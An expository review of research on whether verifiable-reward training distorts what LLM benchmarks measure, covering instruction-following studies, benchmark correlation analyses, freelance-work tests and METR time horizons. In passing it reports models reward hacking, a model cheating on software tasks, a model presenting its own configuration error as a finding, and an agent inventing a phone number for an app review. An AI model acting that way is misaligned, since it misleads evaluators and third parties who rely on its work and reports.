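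Long reasoning can make models worse at following instructions even without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to reason step by step before responding, and IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing valid code formats, but it also led models to focus on content and neglect word limits, or to add helpful explanations when the user had asked for none. When a separate classifier decided which prompts needed reasoning, the Llama model recovered to 69.7%. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differed much less, scoring 85.2% and 83.3%. Most of this evidence therefore concerns how people use a model and reveals little about the effects of its training.

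Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself even less often. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, to reason in a specified language, format or length, and they did so in fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces. This would be expected if training rewarded the answer and did not constrain the reasoning.

Developers can reward a model for following instructions when a program can check the result, but the model may then learn to follow only the kinds of instruction used in training. IFEval tests 25 kinds of requirement, and many leading models score above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which tests 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers interpret these low scores as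 evidence that models overfit to IFEval, but the new requirements also look harder, which would lower scores even without overfitting.

Their training experiment shows more clearly what models can learn. They wrote 29 more kinds of requirement, combined them with IFEval's 25, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 for meeting them. None of IFBench's 58 kinds appeared in the training. For the run in the last row of the table, they also used a reward model to judge the whole response.

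| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Rewarded for requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Also judged by a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is transfer to unfamiliar requirements, and more varied training increased it. Variety within a single requirement also helped. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on a range covering both. *VerIF* (2025) also found that RL on five types of requirement improved performance on most of the types left out of training.

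The 12-point loss on AlpacaEval occurred because the reward did not measure response quality. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. Adding the reward model restored most of the conversation score but removed most of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues demonstrated a trade-off but left open whether a better combination of rewards could avoid it.

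### Automatic grading or an incomplete reward

Song and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that these losses come mainly from what a reward leaves out. When they changed a tenth of the problems but kept the automatic check, abstention recovered. The results on following instructions are consistent with this. Rewarding checkable requirements made models better at requirements they had never practised, but the quality of the response, which the reward did not measure, got worse. *VerIF* combined checks by code with checks by a language model. Without the code checks, the IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.2%, but the score on CFBench, another test of following instructions, hardly changed. Without the language-model checks, the IFEval score fell to 74.7% and the CFBench score fell from 72% to 59%.

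The need for automatic grading still limits how far developers can repair a reward. A program can count sentences but not judge whether an explanation suits a nervous beginner, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many requirements set by real users are hard to verify. Good abstentions are also hard to check automatically. A good reply to the dog's owner would ask for the animal's weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it. AbstentionBench accepts such replies, but a reward that looks for the exact words "I don't know" gives them no credit. A language model could grade them, but that risks reward hacking, which rubric-based training has already produced.

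## What scores on 56 benchmarks have in common

The experiments so far followed particular models through training. Researchers can also compare scores across many models to see whether tests of the same skill correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other skills. This comparison addresses what Messick calls the structural aspect of validity. If the benchmarks labelled "reasoning" don't form a group, there is little basis for combining them into a reasoning score.

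Suppose many models take two reasoning tests and a knowledge test, with these correlations between their scores:

| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Scores on the two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the knowledge test, so both reasoning tests seem to measure something that the knowledge test doesn't. If all three correlations were 0.80, mostly the same models would come top on every test, and the scores would give no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate skills. They could still be separate skills that always improve together.

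### Reasoning and knowledge tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "reasoning", which covers GSM8K, MATH and questions from the American law school entrance exam, and "knowledge", which covers MMLU and medical exam questions. They then correlated the models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks.

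The analysis left out eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the rankings of three models differed from those in HELM, an earlier large study, mainly because of answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

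Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, pairs with the same capability label had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different labels. This calculation excludes summarization, the only capability that differed from the rest. Its two benchmarks are also the only ones scored by counting the word pairs a response shares with a reference text, so the scoring method could explain the difference.

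Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions with a simple form of item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 0. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this equation once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted which of those were correct. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

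If two benchmarks measure different skills, estimating a separate ability for each should predict the hidden answers better than estimating one ability for both. Separate estimates raised AUC on average by only 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more from one another than from knowledge benchmarks.

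The method can detect a large difference between skills. When the researchers paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of not refusing harmless ones, modelling separate abilities instead of a single one raised AUC by 0.062. But scores on these two kinds of test tend to move in opposite directions, which a single ability can't represent. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would detect two skills that improve together.

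Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, reached a similar conclusion about common sense. They tested 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of them, and eight tasks that should require the same skills in richer contexts. If each benchmark measured the skill it is meant to measure, scores on a social commonsense benchmark should best predict scores on tasks about emotions and beliefs, and scores on a physical one should best predict scores on tasks about events and objects. After accounting for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, they found little evidence of such distinct skills.

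The test conditions in the 56-benchmark study may have blurred a real distinction between abilities. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens and told models to give only the final answer on MATH, so ordinary models had little or no room to reason in writing. A puzzle may require different abilities when a model has to answer immediately than when it can work at length.

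Large differences in overall ability between models can also hide distinctions between what tests measure. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and 0.80 with a knowledge test, and all three correlate at 0.90 with overall ability. Among models of equal overall ability, the correlation between the reasoning tests would be (0.85 − 0.90²) ÷ (1 − 0.90²) = 0.21. The correlation between a reasoning test and the knowledge test would be (0.80 − 0.90²) ÷ (1 − 0.90²) = −0.05. Adjusting for overall ability widens the gap between the two correlations from 0.05 to 0.26. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment but recommend it for future work.

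If the labels never marked separate skills, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark was already poor evidence of reasoning in particular, as opposed to general ability, so verifiable-reward training can't have turned a good measure of reasoning into a bad one. But the training could still have made the scores a worse guide to work that none of the benchmarks cover. The researchers excluded any benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so their correlations can't show whether scores on automatically graded tests predict skill at work that can't be graded that way.

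### Answer format

If gradability shapes scores, scores on tests with answer keys should correlate more with one another than with scores on tests without them, whatever skill the tests are supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues examined this with their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They divided the tests into multiple-choice questions, free responses that a program compares with a stored answer, and free responses that an AI judge grades. A shared format (coefficient 0.275) predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did (0.138). Tests with an AI judge formed their own group, while the two formats with stored answers overlapped. When the researchers compared AI-judged tests with all the rest, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

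Every AI-judged benchmark in the comparison tests refusal, so this result may not reflect gradability, even though it matches the expected effect. Models that refuse more harmful requests would score well on all of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks could form a group even if the judge had no effect. Only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, helps separate the two explanations. Its model rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests, which favours an effect of format. However, separate abilities predicted answers to individual questions on it and on two reasoning tests noticeably better than a single ability did (by 0.030 and 0.035).

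The results therefore don't show whether AI-judged tests of conversation, such as AlpacaEval, agree with tests that have answer keys. Yin and colleagues' experiments are more relevant because they produced eight versions of one model with similar MATH500 scores and very different AlpacaEval scores.

The study has better evidence of method effects in its bias benchmarks, several of which score gender and race separately. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same trait from different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem, but it concerns the whole design of each benchmark rather than whether a program can grade it.

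### Before and after October 2024

Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. The split falls close to when this kind of training became prominent, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. If the training had changed what benchmarks measure, the pattern of correlations might differ between the two groups.

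Eight of the nine main findings held in both the older and newer halves of the models. Capability tests with the same label still agreed no more than those with different labels, with a difference of −0.01 in the older half and zero in the newer one. The ninth finding had the same direction in both halves but was less certain because each half had fewer models. When tests were divided simply into AI-judged tests and the rest, the advantage of format over concept grew from 0.43 in the older half to 0.84 in the newer one. This increase is consistent with a growing influence of gradability, but equally consistent with a change in how developers train models to refuse requests.

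This is weak evidence that the scores kept their meaning, because the researchers divided the models by date, not by how they were trained. The newer half mixes reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, with ordinary assistants, such as the small Falcon3 models. The older half also includes a reasoning model, o1-mini. As with Kentucky's school tests, correlations also can't reveal a uniform rise in scores.

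*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a larger change. Krakauer measured how much of the variation in scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval lies along a single dimension. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He notes that four models are too few to confirm a change statistically. Recent models also score close to the maximum on several of these tests, which can weaken correlations even if the underlying skills are as closely related as before.

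### The general factor

A later and larger sample shows no such collapse. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 leading model configurations, so the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts twice. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension, which researchers call a general factor, accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a general factor of similar strength (75%) across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

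A general factor is a statistical regularity in the scores, and a single ability need not be its cause. Krakauer draws this distinction, which psychologists have long debated for human intelligence. Scores could also rise together because developers improve many separate things at once. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor, and newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training.

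Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from scores on the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variation, and a summary with three dimensions accounted for 80.8%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, which predicted less accurately overall. Combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore probably preserve most, but not all, of the differences between models.

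If five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, removing it makes the remaining correlations between them average roughly −0.25, even if only noise is left. When Krakauer removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor, but the two pairs that stayed clearly positive, MATH with graduate-level science and GSM8K with programming, are better evidence of narrower skills.

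### Separating ability from size and error

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, tries to remove two influences that can distort estimates of ability. Model size raises scores on almost everything, and each benchmark has its own sources of error, such as confusing instructions. In the simplest version of the statistical model, a benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities plus an error term for that benchmark. Kearns also lets the number of parameters influence the abilities, and through them the scores.

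Kearns applied this to 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for model size, so size explains only part of the agreement. In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In his preferred model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

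Kearns attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to the better treatment of size, but his own results point elsewhere. A version without size as an influence gave almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%. What both versions share is a transformation of the scores:

transformed score = log((score − chance score) ÷ (1 − score))

On a task with two options, where guessing gives 50%, this makes a rise from 55% to 60% count twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%. The number and strength of the factors therefore depend heavily on how the researcher treats scores near the guessing rate and near the maximum. The new ability estimates predicted scores on unseen tasks with less error on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

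In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. In the structure they preferred, each answer depends on a general ability and an ability specific to that benchmark. General ability rose strongly with model size. The ability specific to IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, did not, but it depended on how developers had tuned the model. Models listed as having a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval ability and 0.22 lower on general ability. They were also 1.03 lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of what Hardy and colleagues call "soft reasoning", though that estimate was much less stable.

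These results are consistent with targeted tuning raising a checkable skill without raising general ability. They don't establish it, because the models differed in many other ways, and those listed as chat models were actually 0.84 units lower on the instruction-following ability. The analysis also requires the specific abilities to be uncorrelated with the general one, so their independence is an assumption. The researchers did find that size and tuning are related differently to the general and specific abilities.

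Specific abilities affect rankings most at the very top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability alone, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Both this study and Kearns's used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its organizers considered it obsolete because its tests did not measure the reasoning and agentic skills that were then improving. The leaderboard probably includes few models with extensive verifiable-reward training. It also contains many modified copies of the same base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 human test takers would.

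### Why a general factor does not make a gain general

Benchmark scores can have a strong general factor even if training one model on mathematics does not improve its other scores. Suppose four models of increasing size score 20, 40, 60 and 80 at mathematics and 25, 45, 65 and 85 at writing. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, because each model scores 5 points higher at writing than at mathematics.

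Now suppose the developer of the third model trains it on mathematics, which raises its mathematics score from 60 to 80 and leaves its writing score at 65. The correlation across the four models falls only to 0.95, but the old rule predicts a writing score of 85, which is 20 points too high. If all four developers do the same, every mathematics score rises by 20 and the correlation returns to 1, but the rule's prediction is 20 points too high for every model.

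Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Similarly, a correlation between benchmark scores across models is no reason to expect that raising one score will raise another. Evidence that a gain is general has to come from training experiments such as those by Huan and colleagues.

### A direct test of invariance

None of these studies tests whether a given benchmark score means the same thing with and without verifiable-reward training. A researcher could start with the answers that Desai and colleagues published for all 53 models, classify the models by training where developers have disclosed it, and repeat the analysis. Reusing the answers would save the computing time needed to collect them, about 1,050 hours on H200 chips. But the models also differ in size, data and age, and the five-token limit would remain.

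A better study would start with many base models of different sizes and families and make several copies of each. One copy would receive verifiable-reward training on mathematics problems, another would learn from worked solutions to the same problems, and a third would train on them with a reward model. Saving each copy at several stages of training would produce the trained and untrained models with overlapping benchmark scores required for the comparison.

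Every copy would then take an ordinary short-answer benchmark and tests of neglected parts of mathematical reasoning, such as writing proofs, finding errors and recognizing problems that have no answer. Mathematicians would grade the proofs blind. The central analysis would fit one equation to all the models:

proof score = a + b × benchmark score + c × trained

Here "trained" is 1 for models with verifiable-reward training and 0 for base models. A negative c would mean trained models write worse proofs than base models with the same benchmark score. In the earlier example, where a trained model scored 76 on the benchmark and 50 on proofs, c would be −26. The researcher should also check whether b differs between the groups, since the gap might widen as scores rise.

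Random error in the benchmark scores could hide such a gap. A base model with an unusually high score probably got it partly by chance, so its proofs will tend to be worse than the score suggests. Trained models score higher on average, so the same score depends less on chance for them, which pushes c upwards. Using many questions and several attempts at each would reduce this problem.

The researcher could also examine individual questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests whether benchmark questions keep the same order of difficulty in different languages, and the same check would work for trained and untrained models. If multiple-choice questions became easier relative to the others after training, that would suggest the model had learned the format. If training made every question easier by the same amount, the order would not change and the analysis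 would record a rise in ability, so the researcher would still need the tests of proofs and other neglected skills.

The copies trained in other ways would help identify the cause of any gap. If the copies trained on worked solutions fell just as far below the base models' line, the choice of problems would be a more likely cause than the automatic reward.

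## Frontier models: benchmark scores and paid work

Researchers outside the AI companies can't run such an experiment on the strongest models because they don't have copies from before and after each stage of training. They can instead look for criterion evidence, evidence that test scores rise and fall with something people care about outside the test. For AI models, a useful criterion is whether a client would accept the model's work in place of a professional's.

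These comparisons are observational. The models differ in size, data and training methods at once, and developers disclose little about any of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for one of the strongest models of 2026, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Evaluators with special access can't supply the missing details either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So if a model improves at both gradable tests and paid work, verifiable-reward training is only one possible cause.

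### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects collected from freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories of work from the freelance site Upwork and include animated advertisements, architectural plans and browser games. Each has a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The average project took a professional about 29 hours, and half took less than 12. The researchers left out team projects and work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring.

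Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. Among the failures, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, about double the next-best model's score. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

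The 41.3% score measures the model against a professional's own work, which would score 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might score lower. When maintainers reviewed SWE-bench patches, they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. Without a similar figure for freelance work, nobody can tell how far 41.3% is from ordinary human performance.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

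FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its research-level set. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the maximum for their scores to show which is better.

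The same model scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The 77-point gap between this and its 97.6% in mathematics does not measure how narrow its skill is, because each score depends on which tasks the benchmark makers chose. Harder mathematics problems or simpler freelance projects would have made the gap smaller. The standards for success also differ, since a FrontierMath problem needs one correct answer, while a client can reject a freelance project for a serious fault in any of its many parts.

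Suppose each project has ten parts that must all be good enough, and the model has the same, independent chance of success on each part. A model that succeeds on 69% of parts completes 0.69¹⁰ = 2.4% of projects. At 85% it completes 20%, and at 91.5% it completes 41%. Under these assumptions, a model that completes only a fifth of the projects already does most of the parts well, and succeeding on another 6.5% of parts doubles the share of projects it completes.

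The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, from about 2.5%, so the strongest models must have improved at more than the tasks that programs can grade. But the rise in FrontierMath scores over the same period is weak evidence that those scores predict success at freelance work. Developers improved many things about their models that year, so almost any other measure of AI progress would have risen too.

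Comparing models released close together reduces this problem. Anthropic reports the following results for three of its models and GPT-6 Astra. All figures are percentages except in the last row, which gives Elo ratings calculated from head-to-head comparisons.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 41.3 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4 | 42.8 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
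| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 51.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 65.6 | 57.2 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), Elo | 1669 | 1569 | 1800 | 1785 |

Fable 5.2 leads on the Remote Labor Index and on every other benchmark in the table except AA-Briefcase, so by these scores it is the strongest model overall. The scores are a poor guide to how far apart the models are, however. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 13 points on FrontierCode but by only 3 on the Remote Labor Index, a gap of about eight projects, which could be due to chance. Fable 5.2 then beat Opus 5.5 by less than 4 points on FrontierCode but by 20 on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.2 below its highest effort setting on the freelance projects,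 so the comparison may understate its lead.

The two tests of professional work also rank the models differently. Opus 5.5 completed half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2 but has a slightly higher rating on AA-Briefcase. "Real work" may therefore be too broad for one test to represent. The table covers only four models and uses benchmarks that Anthropic chose to publish, so it can't show which test better represents the work most people need done.

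### Equal index scores and real work

Developers and commentators often want a single number for a model's ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index supplies one by combining many benchmarks, even when different models have taken different ones. Its statistical model resembles the one Desai and colleagues used for individual questions:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

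For its index, Epoch estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and one capability for each model. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so a model's index score can change as new results arrive. The highest index score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch put Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, and found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

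A single index score can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an earlier overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164. On software engineering alone, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. That three-point gap represents two to three months of progress at the usual rate, so it is noticeable but small.

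Epoch also tests models on work that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and they also had similar scores on the Remote Labor Index. For this pair, similar index scores went with similar results at real work. However, Fable 5.1's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase was 100 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

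Meeting 65% of the requirements still meant failing the task, and the missing 35% may have been the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement.

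Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two newer models and four others all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. The two models with the highest index scores were therefore still not good enough to do the work unattended. They may still differ in how well they do it, because a model that met 60% of the requirements and one that met 95% would both fall short.

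Epoch, a single small organization, created both the tests and the grading criteria. The tests may also understate progress. Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing it even as they do more of the job.

### Longer tasks and harder grading

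METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A 27-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and does not guarantee that the model reliably completes shorter tasks. For example, if the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 67% of tasks that take a person 13.5 hours and 80% of those that take 6.75 hours.

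*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

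METR also included tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Current models are therefore weaker at judgement than at coding, although Kinniment and colleagues found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

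These figures are harder to establish as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer and fewer people can complete them. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated the available tasks. Models may also pass tasks by exploiting weaknesses in them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

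The doubling time is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possibility the available data could not test.

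The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

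Horizons may also be much shorter on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on their models' performance on internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in practice. The comparison supports caution about such extrapolations, but the tasks differed and their lengths were estimated in different ways, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of messier work.

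### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Models also make mistakes on some very easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people can answer easily and tested 18 models on them. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

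The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%. Much of this drop follows from the stricter standard, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The drop still matters for long tasks, because each additional step gives the model another chance to fail.

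Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A program can check a count of mugs as easily as the answer to a mathematics problem, so a simple division between gradable and ungradable skills doesn't explain this weakness. The result suggests that models can stay weak at a gradable skill if their training neglects it or if longer reasoning doesn't improve it. The researchers chose questions that they would be surprised to see a leading model fail, so the results show where models are weak but overstate how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

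Weak perception may also explain part of the gap between models' performance in mathematics and in freelance work, since many freelance projects involve images, video or design. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% at reading charts, only 2.4 points below Fable 5.2, but completed half as many freelance projects.

### Three explanations for the joint rise

Verifiable-reward training could have caused the improvement at paid work, if habits such as checking one's work carry over from mathematics and code to architectural plans and business reports. Mehta and colleagues tested such transfer only between coding tasks, and no comparable experiment has tested whether training a frontier model on gradable tasks improves its freelance work.

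Developers may instead have trained models on a growing range of gradable tasks. They can turn a spreadsheet or a design brief into a training task by writing a checking program or a rubric, so a higher score on the Remote Labor Index may reflect practice on similar projects. A client who wants that kind of work would benefit either way, but someone with an unusual task can expect help only from broad transfer.

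The pace of progress offers some evidence for this explanation. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming. It notes that developers have targeted these subjects and that programs can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup, but the lack of older data could also have hidden an acceleration.

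General progress from larger models and better pretraining could also have raised both scores. That would help explain why models improve at tasks that are hard to score, and why so many benchmarks rise together. But it does not by itself explain why progress accelerated mainly in subjects with easily checked answers. A combination fits the evidence better, with general progress raising most skills and reinforcement learning adding more where developers can grade the work. How far those additional gains spread in frontier models is still unknown. The AI proofs of open problems don't settle this, because by then developers could reward proofs as well as answers.

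The explanations lead to different predictions about work that developers have not prepared for. If the training transfers broadly, a model given more verifiable-reward training should also do better on new kinds of ungradable work, even when its size and pretraining stay the same. If the gains come from practice on similar tasks, the model should improve mainly on work that resembles its training. If they come from larger models, removing the verifiable-reward training should make little difference. Companies could test these predictions by comparing saved versions of their own models, but comparing finished products isn't enough to test them.

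### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models outside benchmarks, by giving an agent a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying its work in detail. It argues, as Karpathy does, that developers can optimize for any task precise enough to appear in a benchmark. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a platform for training them. Even if the test questions stay secret, the training questions may be very similar.

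Benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent may be able to do a task but fail because a website blocks automated visitors or an interface stops working. In an open-world evaluation, researchers can remove obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, provided they record each intervention. They can also spend more on a single attempt. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating that experiment hundreds of times for a benchmark would be too expensive.

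For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, prepare a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review process, which a test of the code alone would have missed. Development cost $25, and repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review cost about $975.

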